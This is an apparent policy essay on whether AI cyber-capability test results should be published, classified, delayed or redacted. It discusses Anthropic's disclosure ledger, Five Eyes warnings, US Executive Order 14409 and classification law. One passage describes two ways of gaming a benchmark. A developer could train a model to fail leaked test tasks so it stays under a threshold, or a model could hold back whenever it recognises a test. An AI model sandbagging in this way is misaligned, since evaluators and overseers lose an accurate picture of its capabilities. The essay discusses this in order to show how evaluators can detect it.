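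According to Anthropic's disclosure dashboard (2026), which covers Mythos Preview and other Claude models, the company had reported 5,087 flaws of all severities in 680 open-source projects by 2 November. It knew of 629 fixes, or about 12% of that total, and a fix protects people only once they install it.

These results are good evidence for giving defenders the model. They are much weaker evidence for publishing an assessment of it, because a maintainer repairing a flaw needs a bug report rather than a benchmark score. Many partners had already been using Mythos Preview for several weeks when Anthropic announced it, so the work could at least start in private. Publication may have added something, since Anthropic believes the project spurred many other organisations to search their own code with publicly available models, but it doesn't name or count them.

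Governments later gave a similar warning without any scores. On 22 June 2026, the leaders of the cyber security agencies in the Five Eyes, the intelligence partnership of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, issued a joint call to action, NSA's *Five Eyes Cyber Security Agencies Statement* (2026). They predicted that frontier models would exceed the industry's expectations and transform both attack and defence. "The timeline is not years, it is months," they wrote. CyberScoop, in *Intel agencies*, interpreted this as a forecast that the hacking skills of restricted models would be broadly available within the year. The agencies' wording is less definite about what would happen in those months.

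They asked organisations to do five things:

- remove unnecessary access and external connections, and isolate systems that don't need to be exposed
- install security updates faster
- deal with old systems that no longer get support
- limit who can reach critical systems, with strong authentication and regular reviews
- rehearse for a breach, on the assumption that one will happen

The agencies also urged defenders to use AI themselves. They did not mention any model, test or score, and CyberScoop notes that they did not specifically cite classified sources either.

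### Checking what a developer claims

The second argument is about trust:

1. A developer can profit from exaggerating its model's skill or its safety, so its word is not enough.
2. Outsiders can check a claim only if they have both the method and the result.
3. Therefore developers should publish both.

The security writer Bruce Schneier, for example, wants to check Anthropic's claims but can't. In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, Schneier (2026) called the project "a fantastic PR move", rejected the common view that Mythos Preview is better than other models at finding flaws, and found the patching data suspicious. He complained that Anthropic withheld the details and asked people to trust it.

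AISI's range results don't settle that dispute, because attacking a simulated network is a different skill from finding new flaws in software. Testing Schneier's claim would require a fair comparison of several models on the same unfamiliar code, with the method published.

Carlini and colleagues admitted that withholding details made some of their claims hard to verify, so they published hashes as a partial solution. A hash is a short string of characters calculated from a file. Nobody can feasibly work back from the hash to the file, or find a different file that gives the same hash. Anthropic could therefore publish the hash of a bug report in April and the report itself after the flaw was fixed, and anyone could confirm that the two matched. A match proves that Anthropic had the file in April, but not that the file described a real or serious flaw. Carlini and colleagues concede that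 the files could have been empty.

Anthropic later extended the method to a public ledger, with an entry for each flaw it had reported or planned to report. About five months into the project, *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) compared the ledger with the headline figures on the company's dashboard. The dashboard listed 421 fixes, but the ledger showed 202. Of the flaws that both Claude and a maintainer had rated, Claude rated 91.5% as high or critical, while the maintainers rated only 51.3% that way. Patrick Garrity works for VulnCheck, which sells information about vulnerabilities and so competes for the same readers. But he used Anthropic's own data, and anyone can repeat his count.

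Some of the discrepancies may be innocent, since Anthropic reveals the details of each flaw in stages. Others may come from differing definitions. Garrity was sceptical of Anthropic's claim that 91.4% of the flaws its reviewers had checked were real. In November the figure was 94.2%, which, according to the dashboard, included bugs that somebody had already reported and real bugs that the maintainer was unlikely to fix. Anthropic can therefore count a flaw as "valid" even if it is of no interest to the software's maintainer. Without the definition, a reader might think that one side had to be wrong.

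Of the four arguments, I think this one has the best evidence, though its second premise is too strong.

AISI checked Mythos Preview with access that the public did not have, and it could have sent its findings only to ministers. Private checking can catch a false claim, but everyone else has to trust the checker. Publication also lets readers compare different checkers' findings. Because OpenAI and AISI both published, outsiders can see that they disagree about how well GPT-6 Astra keeps to its instructions.

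### Holding developers to their thresholds

The third argument is about accountability:

1. Developers promise stronger safeguards, or a restricted release, when a model passes a capability threshold.
2. Legislators and customers can hold a developer to that promise only if they can see the threshold and the results.
3. Therefore both should be public.

Just Security's *Too Dangerous to Deploy* comes close to this position. It criticises the US government for letting companies choose their own safeguards, because it considers that approach unlikely to produce consistent, verifiable safeguards. It does not call for published scores, but it is hard to verify that a safeguard is strong enough without knowing how capable the model is, and under US Executive Order 14409 even the threshold is classified.

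The clearest example of outsiders enforcing a published rule is VulnCheck's check of Anthropic's disclosure deadline. Anthropic's policy is normally to reveal a flaw within 90 days of reporting it. In June, VulnCheck counted 10 findings that had passed the deadline without appearing in the ledger, and 168 more that would reach it in the next 30 days. Anthropic added to the ledger later that summer, though there is no evidence that the criticism was the reason. VulnCheck could do the count because both the rule and the dates were public. Capability thresholds are mostly vaguer than a 90-day limit, so even with published scores there would be more room to argue about whether a developer had kept its word.

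Another problem with the second premise is that powerful people have other ways to get information. Andrew Garbarino, who chairs the Homeland Security Committee in the US House of Representatives, told CyberScoop that the Five Eyes warning matched what his committee had heard in roundtables, briefings and hearings with industry leaders. A bank that buys a lot from a developer can ask for test results under a confidentiality agreement. The argument works better for smaller customers, voters and legislators who don't get briefings.

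### Protecting people outside the circle

The fourth argument starts from how few organisations have access:

1. Most organisations that attackers might target have no security clearance and no access to the restricted models.
2. Classified reports and partner programmes therefore don't reach them.
3. Only public knowledge can protect them.

The first premise is easy to support. By June, Project Glasswing had about 200 members, but Anthropic thought hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced cyber tools. Just Security mentions schools, hospitals and utilities that can't afford good defences, and European allies who question why a private American company is making decisions that affect their national security. In *Six Reasons Claude Mythos Is an Inflection Point for AI*, Gordon Goldstein, a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations,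 expects the project to reach only a tiny share of the world's vulnerable infrastructure at first. He predicts that the United States will protect its own interests first and that other countries will struggle to prepare.

Governments can also lose access to a model. In June 2026 the US government placed export controls on Anthropic's newer models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and the company shut off access to both. By October it was offering a successor, Mythos 5.1, to approved security teams. An allied government that relied on either model would have had to wait for decisions in Washington, but it could have kept any report it had already downloaded.

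Published results matter more to allied governments without their own testing institutes than to small organisations, which get most of their security from suppliers. When Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in Firefox, it protected every school that installed the update, including schools where nobody had heard of Mythos Preview. Small organisations do need to know that updates have become more urgent, but a short notice is enough for that. An allied government without a testing institute has to decide how much to spend on defence, or whether to ask for access. If the results are published, it can examine AISI's evidence itself, whereas with a classified assessment it would have only what its partners chose to pass on.

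### Do defenders need the scores?

The strongest objection to publishing these results is that defenders need advice and patches instead. A hospital administrator who reads that a model completed 22 of 32 steps on a test network still doesn't know which server to fix first.

The advice published with the results strongly supports the objection, because it hardly depends on those results. AISI's advice after testing Mythos Preview was ordinary good practice. The Five Eyes agencies acknowledged that their five actions were "not new", and Anthropic wrote much the same of the advice in its May update. AISI and the NCSC had published joint guidance for defenders on 30 March, a week before the announcement, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Security Institute Advocates Security Best Practices After Mythos Test*. The Center for Internet Security writes in *Mythos AI* that the change is in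 the speed and volume of newly found flaws, and that unknown flaws have always been part of the problem.

A supporter of publication can reply that organisations have had this advice for decades and often ignored it. Scores might persuade them to act on it now. The best evidence that anyone has used scores this way is *AI cyber threats* (Kendall and Jarvis, 2026), a letter to British business leaders dated 15 April from the technology secretary, Liz Kendall, and the security minister, Dan Jarvis. They told business leaders that AISI had found Mythos Preview substantially more capable at cyber offence than any model it had assessed before, and that capabilities were now doubling every four months instead of every eight. They asked boards to discuss cyber risk, get the government's basic security certificate (Cyber Essentials) and sign up for free warnings of possible attacks. They said they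 would recommend the same measures against traditional threats.

IT Security Guru (2026) quotes Muhammad Yahya Patel, an adviser at the security company Huntress, who thought the doubling time was the detail that should stop every leader in their tracks. The four-month figure was rounded from AISI's 4.7 months. Doubling every four months means eightfold growth over a year, while doubling every 4.7 months means a little less than sixfold. The business leaders who received the letter could not see the difference until AISI published its estimate in May.

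A few readers used more detailed findings. Willison (2026) quotes Drew Breunig, who derived a rule from Mythos Preview's steady gains with a larger token budget: to secure a system, a defender must spend more tokens finding exploits than attackers will spend using them. The rule extrapolates from a test network to real software and ignores defences that don't involve finding flaws. Clyde & Co's *AI-powered cyber threats* (2026) repeated AISI's caveat that its ranges had no active defenders.

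The announcement also prompted more practical work. The Stack describes a 30-page paper, "Getting Mythos Ready", by senior security figures including Jen Easterly and Rob Joyce. They recommended dividing networks into segments, so that an intruder in one part can't easily reach the rest, and planting decoys to reveal intruders. ITPro's *Why patching velocity matters as Claude Mythos supercharges vulnerability discovery* reports that Ollie Whitehouse, the NCSC's chief technology officer, told British organisations to prepare for a surge of software updates. Both responses depend on knowing that models can now find and exploit large numbers of flaws, but neither seems to require an exact success rate.

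The list of reported flaws is more directly useful, because administrators can check it for programs their organisation runs. Coopersmith (2026), in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, shared the dashboard with an open-source security mailing list the day after Anthropic introduced it, when it showed 1,596 flaws in 281 projects. Later versions name individual programs once the disclosure window has closed.

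This is weak evidence that defenders need the scores. It shows ministers, advisers and commentators using the comparison with earlier models, the rate of progress, the token results and a caveat, but none of these documents identifies an organisation that installed updates sooner, or bought better defences, because of a published score. The British letter cited test results and the Five Eyes statement did not, so comparing how many British firms signed up for Cyber Essentials or the free warning service after each could give a rough indication of whether the scores made a difference. The comparison would be imperfect, because the second warning reached people who had already heard the first.

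The Five Eyes statement may also have been more convincing because of what others had published. CyberScoop noted that much of the agencies' reasoning matched what public experts had been saying for months. If no one had published any results, the agencies would have been asking businesses to accept an alarming forecast on their authority alone. Some would have accepted it, and a hospital could still learn from such a summary that it should patch faster, but someone like Garrity would have no evidence to check.

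## The case for classifying the results

People who favour secrecy want to hide different things. A government might want to conceal how capable its country's models are, what the tests contain, or the score at which officials would step in. It might also worry that a test would reveal how its own hackers work and which networks interest them. Each worry calls for a different kind of secrecy, and someone can accept one without the others.

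The clearest example of a government choosing secrecy came in June 2026, when President Trump told a group of agencies to assess the cyber skills of AI models through a classified process. He did not say why the process should be classified.

### Executive Order 14409

Trump signed the order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), on 2 June. It gave three departments 60 days to set up a benchmarking process and a framework for working with developers. The departments were the Treasury, the Department of War (through the National Security Agency, or NSA) and Homeland Security (through its cyber security agency, CISA).

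The agencies must "develop and maintain a classified benchmarking process" that assesses the advanced cyber capabilities of AI models. The process must also set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The NSA's director makes the determination after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser, the head of CISA and others. NIST, which houses the civilian testing centre CAISI, is only consulted, although AI benchmarks and standards have traditionally been NIST's job, according to the National Law Review.

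The agencies share their assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate". Breaking Defense (2026) points out that a company might therefore never learn how its own model performed.

The framework for developers is voluntary. A developer can ask whether a model it is working on is covered. If it is, the developer can help choose the "trusted partners" who get the model early, and can give the government access for up to 30 days before the planned release to those partners, which may be well before the public release. Trump also ruled out reading this part of the order as authority for compulsory licences, preclearance or permits for new models. But a developer can't opt out of assessment. Christopher Koopman, who runs the Abundance Institute, complained that the NSA decides through "a classified benchmark you can't see or contest".

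The order does not bar companies from publishing their own results, and OpenAI published some for GPT-6 Astra three months later. The order also gives no explicit reason for secrecy. Its statement of purpose mentions "new national security considerations" and the theft of American intellectual property by adversaries, but does not connect either to the benchmarking.

The order also leaves some doubt about how much is secret. It uses the word "classified" to describe the benchmarking process. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reports that the threshold is classified too. That is a natural reading, because the process produces the threshold, but the order would also allow officials to classify the tests and publish the threshold.

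The order does provide for defenders in other ways. It set up a clearinghouse to coordinate finding software flaws and distributing patches, and it told CISA to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get security tools, including covered models where appropriate. If these measures work, they weaken the argument that only published results can protect organisations without a security clearance. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that the order relies on existing budgets and that the Treasury had not specifically asked for money for the clearinghouse.

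### What officials have said since

About a week after Trump signed the order, it emerged that officials including National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross had told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments while agencies implemented the order. Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, which carries a Wall Street Journal report, links this to national security but gives no detailed reason. Some officials saw the halt as a sign that Cairncross and his allies wanted more say over model evaluation. The halt is therefore weak evidence that anyone had judged the published results harmful.

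Senator Ted Budd objected within the month. In his *CAISI Letter* (Budd, 2026), he accepted that adversaries might steal American technology or attack American infrastructure, but asked the White House to let CAISI publish "to the extent possible". He argued that open findings help other researchers. He also liked that CAISI had publicly compared Chinese models with American ones and exposed security weaknesses in DeepSeek's.

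In July, CAISI and AISI published their joint assessment of the Chinese model Kimi K3. A government that wanted to hide its own country's capability might well keep publishing about a rival's, but one assessment isn't enough to show that either government has such a policy.

The White House announced on 3 August that it had finished the voluntary framework on time, but would not reveal the contents. An official told Axios that the administration would not "broadcast" information to everyone merely because it was unclassified. The next day, staff went through the framework with invited companies, and Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) cited three sources as saying there were no plans to release it. Semafor asked the White House for its reasons and got no reply.

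Some of the contents came out anyway. Sources told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that:

- a covered model is closed-source, has state-of-the-art capabilities and poses national security risks, with no clear definition of the last two
- the framework excludes open models and does not restrict them after release
- during the review, reviewers keep the model in a high-security environment, limit staff access and log who uses it
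- officials from several agencies take part in the review

Companies at the meeting could not scan or photograph the document, so they are largely relying on memory, according to a second Axios *Scoop* (2026) in September. Fortune (2026) reports that those present agreed to the arrangement, and that the public and much of the industry still don't know the thresholds or who the trusted partners are.

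Later statements have not given a reason either. On 27 August, the NSA's deputy director, Tim Kosiba, said his agency wanted access to "all" AI models but did not say which companies were taking part (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says*). Around the start of November, the administration declined to give key documents about the framework to a non-profit that had sued for them (The Information, *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*). On 8 November, ABC News reported that CAISI, by then renamed CAISSI, had stopped publishing its research (*Staff at the US center for AI safety*, 2026).

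On 2 December, the National Cyber Director's office, the NSA and CISA said in a joint statement that American AI companies had told them of discoveries that affect the security of some cryptography now in use. The agencies concluded that the discoveries posed no immediate and widespread threat, and urged faster upgrades. The Paypers' *ONCD, NSA, and CISA flag SI risks to cryptography* notes that they did not name the affected systems. ("SI" stands for super intelligence, the administration's preferred term.) The agencies did not explain why they left out the names, but the likely reason is that naming the systems would show attackers where to look. The reason for withholding a benchmark score is less obvious.

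### Hiding the level of national capability

Navies don't publish how deep their submarines can dive. A rival that knew the figure could build a weapon that went just deep enough, but one that has to guess may spend too much or too little. If AI models are becoming part of how a state attacks networks, its government has a similar reason to hide how good the models are.

Reed Albergotti, a technology columnist, touches on this argument in a column for Semafor's *View* that is mostly about how little anyone knows yet about making AI safe. He thinks the real use of the American framework is to give the government a head start on what is coming. That could be valuable for offensive and defensive cyber capabilities, which he describes as "something you'd want to keep private anyway". He does not develop the point into a full defence of classification.

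The case for classification depends on the state being able to use the models. The Mythos Preview card did not establish whether it could. On 5 June, Trump issued National Security Presidential Memorandum 11, which directs the security agencies to work with industry to make the most advanced models "broadly available to national security professionals", according to the Congressional Research Service. The memorandum doesn't show which units have which models, or whether they use them in attacks, but it makes tests of a leading American model more relevant to assessing what the American state can do.

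Some test results are more worth hiding than others. AISI's ten runs of Mythos Preview on The Last Ones left a wide margin of error, even for a weakly defended network. An intelligence agency could run the same model a hundred times against a copy of a real, defended network, with experienced operators, its own hacking tools and no misuse filters. A foreign planner would learn a lot from the results, including answers to several questions that the public documents leave open, so the government has a good case for keeping them secret.

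The case for classification is much weaker for a CyberGym score or a ranking of commercial models. A rival government can learn little from either about defended networks, and nothing about targets or operators. The argument from national capability therefore supports classifying a government's most realistic tests, but not every cyber assessment.

### Keeping the tests from leaking

Contamination is one reason to keep tests secret. In October, Max Fenkell, head of global policy at Scale AI, said while discussing a chemistry benchmark that models "overfit" to widely distributed tests, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*. This means that they get good at those questions without getting equally good at the subject. Governments therefore need tests of their own that no model has been trained on. Scale builds tests for the US government and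 has an interest in selling them, and Fenkell was not arguing for classification, but the same problem affects cyber tests.

Leaked tasks can inflate a model's benchmark score. In a hypothetical benchmark of 100 tasks, a model can solve 40% without having seen the solutions. If 30 of the tasks leak and their solutions get into the training data, the model solves all 30 and 40% of the other 70, which is 28, so it scores 58 instead of 40.

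A developer could also use the leak to lower the score. If it wanted to avoid having its model designated as covered, it could train the model to fail whenever it recognised one of the 30 tasks, and the model would then score only 28. The model's real ability is 40 in both cases, but with a threshold of 50, it would look dangerous enough to be covered in the first case and clearly safe in the second.

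The 70 secret tasks also let the evaluator catch the problem by comparing scores. In the first case the model solves 100% of the leaked tasks and 40% of the rest. In the second it solves none of the leaked tasks and 40% of the rest. A gap that large is hard to explain innocently. The comparison only works if the evaluator has kept enough tasks secret, and it would not catch a model that recognised whenever it was being tested and held back on every task.

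All this is a reason to hide the tasks rather than the scores. Irregular writes unpublished tests and still reports how GPT-6 Astra did on them. AISI published the Zero Energy results without giving anyone the network. A long description of where a model got stuck may help somebody rebuild the task, but an evaluator can leave that out.

Secrecy also prevents outsiders from finding mistakes in the tests. Readers know about the grading errors on Cybench and the configuration mistake in Zero Energy only because the evaluators disclosed them. An error in a classified benchmark could last for years unless someone inside the agency noticed it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA both sets the standard and judges models against it. Giving some independent experts security clearances could address that objection without making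 the tasks public.

### Keeping the threshold secret

This is a reconstruction of the argument for keeping the threshold secret. Suppose the US government announced it would review any model that completed a particular cyber range in half of its attempts. A developer could adjust a model to finish slightly less often, or run the test with a small token budget and a poor scaffold to get a low score. Foreign governments would also learn how much cyber capability the US government considers alarming, and might conclude that it wasn't worried about anything below that level.

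Companies design products around published limits. After the United States restricted exports of Nvidia's A100 chip to China in 2022, Nvidia sold Chinese customers the A800, a version whose slower connections between chips kept it under the limit.

But governments have long dealt with this problem. Michelle De Mooy, an AI policy consultant, points out in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026) that export-control rules have published unclassified thresholds for decades, such as the length of an encryption key or the performance of a computer, while the methods of assessment stayed classified, so companies could work out what the law required. She suggests a similar split for AI. The government would publish a computing or capability screen that told developers whether they faced a review, and keep its detailed tests secret.

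Her comparison is weakened by the fact that a model's cyber score depends on who elicits it and how much they spend, whereas anyone who measures the length of an encryption key gets the same answer. A published capability threshold would therefore be easier to dodge than a limit on key length. A computing threshold would be harder to dodge, since a developer can't easily hide a large training run, but it would be a worse guide to cyber skill. The government could use both, and reserve the right to test a model that fell just short of either.

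The argument for secrecy is also weaker for a voluntary programme, because a developer that does not want its model reviewed can decline to take part instead of training it to score 49%. Gaming would matter more if the designation itself lost a company customers or brought restrictions, and the public doesn't know whether it does. Secrecy also prevents developers that want to cooperate from knowing in advance whether they should. The threshold seems to have the weakest case for secrecy of anything the government might withhold.

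### Protecting the state's own methods and targets

A test can also reveal information about the tester. This argument, too, is mostly a reconstruction, although De Mooy accepts part of it by allowing for classified tests and methods.

If the NSA reported that a model found 7 of the 20 flaws its own researchers know about in a certain make of router, the report would show how capable the model is, but it would also reveal to every foreign government that the NSA has a stock of 20 flaws in that router. The manufacturer's customers in those countries would presumably replace it. A description of a practice network can be just as revealing if an agency built the network with the same mail software, industrial controllers and security products as a foreign ministry it was targeting.

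Second-hand evidence suggests that the NSA makes comparisons of this kind. Claw Times, citing a Bloomberg report of 30 April, writes that the agency was benchmarking Mythos Preview against its existing internal tools and research methods. If so, publishing the result in full would show how fast those tools are. Even a statement such as "the model was three times faster" would reveal their speed to a reader who knew how fast Mythos Preview was.

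The strongest reason to classify results is that they can reveal secrets the government put into the test. Intelligence agencies protect their methods and targets whether or not AI is involved, so this reason doesn't depend on any theory about how rivals respond to benchmark scores. It applies only to tests that contain such secrets. A developer testing its model on CyberGym has no secret router flaws to give away, and neither does a civilian institute that built its network from commercial parts.

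Even then, the government might be able to release the overall verdict and keep the comparison secret. But it would have to be careful about patterns in what it published. If officials always published results for ordinary office networks and never for railway signalling, readers would start to wonder whether railway signalling was vulnerable.

The Congressional Research Service warns that concentrating sensitive details about models and cyber threats in federal systems could make those systems a target. If all the results were kept in one classified system, a foreign intelligence service that broke in would get all of them, unredacted.

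### What American law allows

The general rules for classifying information are in Executive Order 13526, which President Obama signed in December 2009. Under that order, an official with the authority to classify may do so only if three further conditions hold:

- the US government owns the information, produced it, had someone produce it on the government's behalf, or controls it
- the information falls into one of eight listed categories
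- the official can identify or describe damage to national security that would reasonably be expected from unauthorised disclosure

A cyber assessment could fall into several of the categories: intelligence sources and methods, and cryptology; scientific and technological matters that relate to national security; and the vulnerabilities and capabilities of systems and infrastructure. The first condition is much harder to satisfy, because private companies do most of the work on AI models.

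Obama's order also limits what officials can classify. They may not classify information to hide a violation of law, avoid embarrassment or restrain competition, and they should leave information unclassified if they have significant doubt about the need to classify it. They also may not classify basic scientific research that is not clearly related to national security. That rule would probably protect a paper on the statistics of repeated trials. It would do little to protect a report on how often a model can take over a military network, since the connection to national security is obvious and the work is hardly basic research.

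Trump's order tells agencies to build a classified process, but each document still has to meet these conditions. A president can change the general rules with a new order, but an executive order mainly binds the government and people who have accepted secrecy obligations through a clearance or a contract. The government would normally need a statute or a court order to stop a company with no such obligations from publishing its own work, and the First Amendment makes it very hard to get a court to forbid publication in advance.

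Nuclear weapons are the big exception. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 creates a category called Restricted Data, which covers the design, manufacture and use of atomic weapons, the production of the special nuclear material that goes into them, and the use of that material to produce energy. Lawyers call this information "born secret" because it is secret from the moment it exists, unless the government has declassified it. The government maintains that this applies even to information a private person worked out.

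Restricted Data has no equivalent for cyber capability. A developer's test transcripts might contain Restricted Data if it tested whether its model could design a warhead, but not if it tested whether the model could break into a company network, however alarming the result.

### Three tests, and who could classify them

The simplest case is a company testing its own new model on a practice network, with its own staff and money. The government can't classify the result, because it didn't commission the test and doesn't own or control the result. Executive Order 14409 doesn't change that. The Mythos Preview card largely reports tests of this kind. If the company sends a copy of its results to the NSA, the agency can classify the analysis it writes, but the company can still publish the original.

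The government can still ask a company to keep quiet, and the company might have good reason to agree. De Mooy writes that in the first two months under the order, the government applied pressure and the laboratories probably calculated that resisting would hurt them more than complying. The government had also used an export-control order to keep Anthropic's leading models offline for nineteen days. A company with that experience may hesitate to publish something officials would prefer to keep private. Such silence doesn't require classification, and the limits in Obama's order don't apply to it.

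The results of a joint test are harder to classify. In May 2026, CAISI signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI that allow testing in classified environments, with evaluators from several agencies. Edwards (2026) reports in *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies* that developers often supply models with reduced safeguards or none. If one of these companies supplies the model and an agency supplies the practice network and a list of secret flaws, the agency can classify the network, the flaws and any transcripts that would reveal them. But the government cannot classify the company's earlier results on its own tests.

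The score from the joint test is more difficult to classify. Government staff helped produce it on government systems, so officials could probably satisfy the first condition, but they would still have to describe the damage its release would do. The contract may also matter, because it can restrict publication by either side even if nothing is classified. Executive Order 14409 makes government access subject to confidentiality and nondisclosure requirements. The order's wording suggests that these mainly protect the developer's secrets, but the agencies have not published the framework that spells them out. NIST's earlier agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI did not promise public results, according to the Congressional Research Service.

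A developer might be allowed to report that its model finished the company's own cyber range in 6 of 10 attempts, but not that it finished the government's range in 9 of 10. A reader of the system card would see the lower figure without knowing that the higher one existed.

If the government runs the whole test, it can classify the results as long as they meet the other conditions. Classification would be easiest for an NSA test that used secret flaws, and hardest for a civilian test that used a public benchmark and a model anyone can buy. The government can still classify a result if a company has already published a similar score, but the damage from disclosure is harder to describe.

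The government can also choose not to publish the results, which is much simpler. No general rule requires CAISI to make them public. A citizen can request documents under the Freedom of Information Act, but the act exempts confidential business information, some internal deliberations, and classified material. When officials told CAISI to stop issuing reports, they didn't need to show that each report would damage national security.

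American law gives the government firm control over its own tests, some control over joint ones, and very little over what companies publish about themselves. That control largely addresses the concern about revealing methods and targets, because those secrets are the government's. It does little to hide national capability, because rivals can still judge American models by reading the developers' system cards, which the government could not remove without the companies' consent or a new law.

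### What Britain could withhold

AISI is part of a government department, so British ministers can decide not to publish its results. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* treats AISI as the British government's main office for this work and its American counterpart as sidelined. AISI publishes most of the detailed government test results that foreign analysts now read.

AISI's staff are bound by the Official Secrets Act 1989, which makes it an offence for civil servants and government contractors to disclose certain damaging information about subjects such as defence, intelligence and international relations. The Freedom of Information Act 2000 lets departments refuse requests on grounds including national security and commercial interests. It also exempts information supplied by the security agencies, including GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency that the NCSC is part of,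 and information that another state provided in confidence. If the NSA shared a classified result with AISI in confidence, a freedom of information request for it would probably fail.

None of this gives ministers a general power to classify a private company's tests of its own model. They could ask the company not to publish the results, or make that a condition of a contract. If the developer were American, they would probably also have to persuade the US government.

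## The case for delaying, redacting or limiting the audience

Companies decide most of what rivals can read about their models, and they already withhold much of it. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, it published the model's test scores but not the names of the products the model had broken into. The middle view is that this practice should be a rule. A rival would most want working exploits and the techniques that get the best performance from a model, while the public mostly needs to know how capable the model is and how fast that is changing. If these details are different, a publisher can release what the public needs and withhold what a rival would most want.

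Tiered disclosure means giving different readers different amounts of detail, for example a public summary and a full report for cleared officials. A publisher can also give everyone the same details, but later.

### Delaying a result and delaying a model

A developer can hold back a model without holding back news of what the model can do, and vice versa. On 7 August, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company had concluded the night before that it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities in Astra. OpenAI then delayed parts of the model's development and release while it strengthened its safeguards. The first customers got access on 3 September, 27 days after the public learned of the risk.

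By contrast, AISI published its Zero Energy result almost three months after GPT-6 Astra went on sale. The delay probably had more to do with the work of testing than with secrecy.

Delaying a model's release keeps it away from criminals and gives defenders time, but a rival government can still read the published results. A delay in publishing those results keeps them from the rival, but also from defenders. Someone can agree with OpenAI's decision to hold Astra back and still have no reason to want its scores hidden.

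### How researchers disclose software flaws

Coordinated vulnerability disclosure is the obvious precedent, because security researchers have argued for decades about when to release dangerous information. The usual procedure has four steps:

1. The researcher reports the flaw privately to whoever maintains the software.
2. A clock starts, most often for 90 days.
3. If the maintainer releases a fix, the researcher may wait a little longer so that people can install it.
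4. The researcher publishes the details, even if the deadline has passed without a fix.

The last step puts pressure on slow maintainers, who sometimes resent it. Tech Brew reports that Google and Microsoft clashed in 2015 over how rigidly Google applied its 90-day deadline. Google's Project Zero team now normally waits another 30 days after a fix before publishing details. The CERT Coordination Center, which handles reports for many researchers, has a default deadline of 45 days.

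Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* (2026) sets a default disclosure deadline of 90 days, with a possible 14-day extension if the maintainer is making progress. If attackers are already exploiting a critical flaw, the target is 7 days, with a possible 7-day extension. Anthropic generally waits 45 days after a fix before publishing full technical details.

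In *Observations on Anthropic's Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger*, Garrity finds this contradictory because the policy also promises to share details after 90 days or once a patch is out, whichever comes first. The policy most likely means that Anthropic publishes some details when the patch appears and the rest 45 days later, but it doesn't define which details belong to each stage.

A bigger gap is that the deadlines run from when Anthropic reports a flaw, not from when Claude finds it. By November, Claude models had produced 37,966 candidate flaws, and Anthropic had reported 5,087. Many of the others may turn out to be false alarms or duplicates, but a real flaw among them can go unreported indefinitely without breaking any deadline. In June, Garrity estimated that Anthropic would need about 2.4 years to clear its backlog at its pace until then.

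In April, Carlini and colleagues described some of the unpatched flaws Mythos Preview had found, but didn't name the affected software. One flaw was in a virtual machine monitor, the program that keeps cloud customers' systems separate. They wrote that a malicious customer could use it to write into the host computer's memory and that this could easily crash the host, but that the model had failed to build a working exploit. They left out the technical details and printed a hash of the withheld document.

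Anthropic also published hashes for the other unpatched findings discussed in the post, but not for the thousands of flaws the post left out. The hashed findings included browser exploits, flaws in cryptography libraries and a way past a smartphone's lock screen. A foreign intelligence service could learn from the headings alone that Anthropic had a lock-screen bypass, but not for which phone. Anthropic promised to release the document behind each hash within 135 days of reporting the flaw. For a flaw reported on the day of the post, that meant by 20 August.

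The precedent works well for anything somebody can fix. In an early proposal, *Reporting structure for vulnerabilities*, Anthropic wanted developers to use a similar process to tell each other about significant risks in their models and how to reduce them. The precedent fits test scores poorly because no maintainer can fix a score, so there is no natural date for publishing it, and an attacker can't use it to break into anything.

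### A fixed delay

A government or an industry agreement could still set a date, for instance by requiring evaluators to wait a fixed number of months before publishing any cyber result. If evaluators must wait D months after a test, and attackers get a comparable model L months after it, the published result gives defenders L − D months of warning.

Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* reports that David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, said in June 2026 that the United States led China by only six to nine months. If attackers were also six to nine months behind, delaying publication by three months would leave defenders with three to six months' warning, and delaying it by six months would leave them with three at most. Sacks's figure is one man's estimate, and Axios also cites Stanford's AI Index, which suggests that Chinese models have largely caught up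 in quality. In that case, almost any delay would leave defenders with no warning.

A rival that knows how long publication is delayed can adjust for it, so it loses less information. Using AISI's doubling time of 4.7 months, an analyst can multiply a three-month-old time horizon by 2^(3/4.7), or about 1.6, to estimate the current one, and a six-month-old time horizon by about 2.4. This correction fails when a model jumps ahead of the trend, as Mythos Preview did. A fixed delay therefore mostly hides unexpected jumps, which defenders most need to hear about.

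A delay is easier to defend when it lasts until a specific event that makes publication less risky. A bug report becomes much less dangerous once people have installed the fix, and a trick for getting past a filter becomes less useful once the developer has blocked it.

### A threshold without scores

A developer can also announce that a model has crossed a threshold without publishing the measurements. OpenAI's August notice about Astra was similar, defining the Critical level but giving no test results, though it called that level possible, not confirmed. A developer can release a statement this coarse early because it doesn't have to finish its tests first.

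On 1 September, OpenAI confirmed that Astra met its Critical threshold for cyber capability, the first of its models to do so. This time it included some evidence, such as a perfect score on ExploitBench and two zero-days that Astra had found and used during another test. It published the full system card two days later. The effect on readers would have been quite different if OpenAI had published only the label and its definition.

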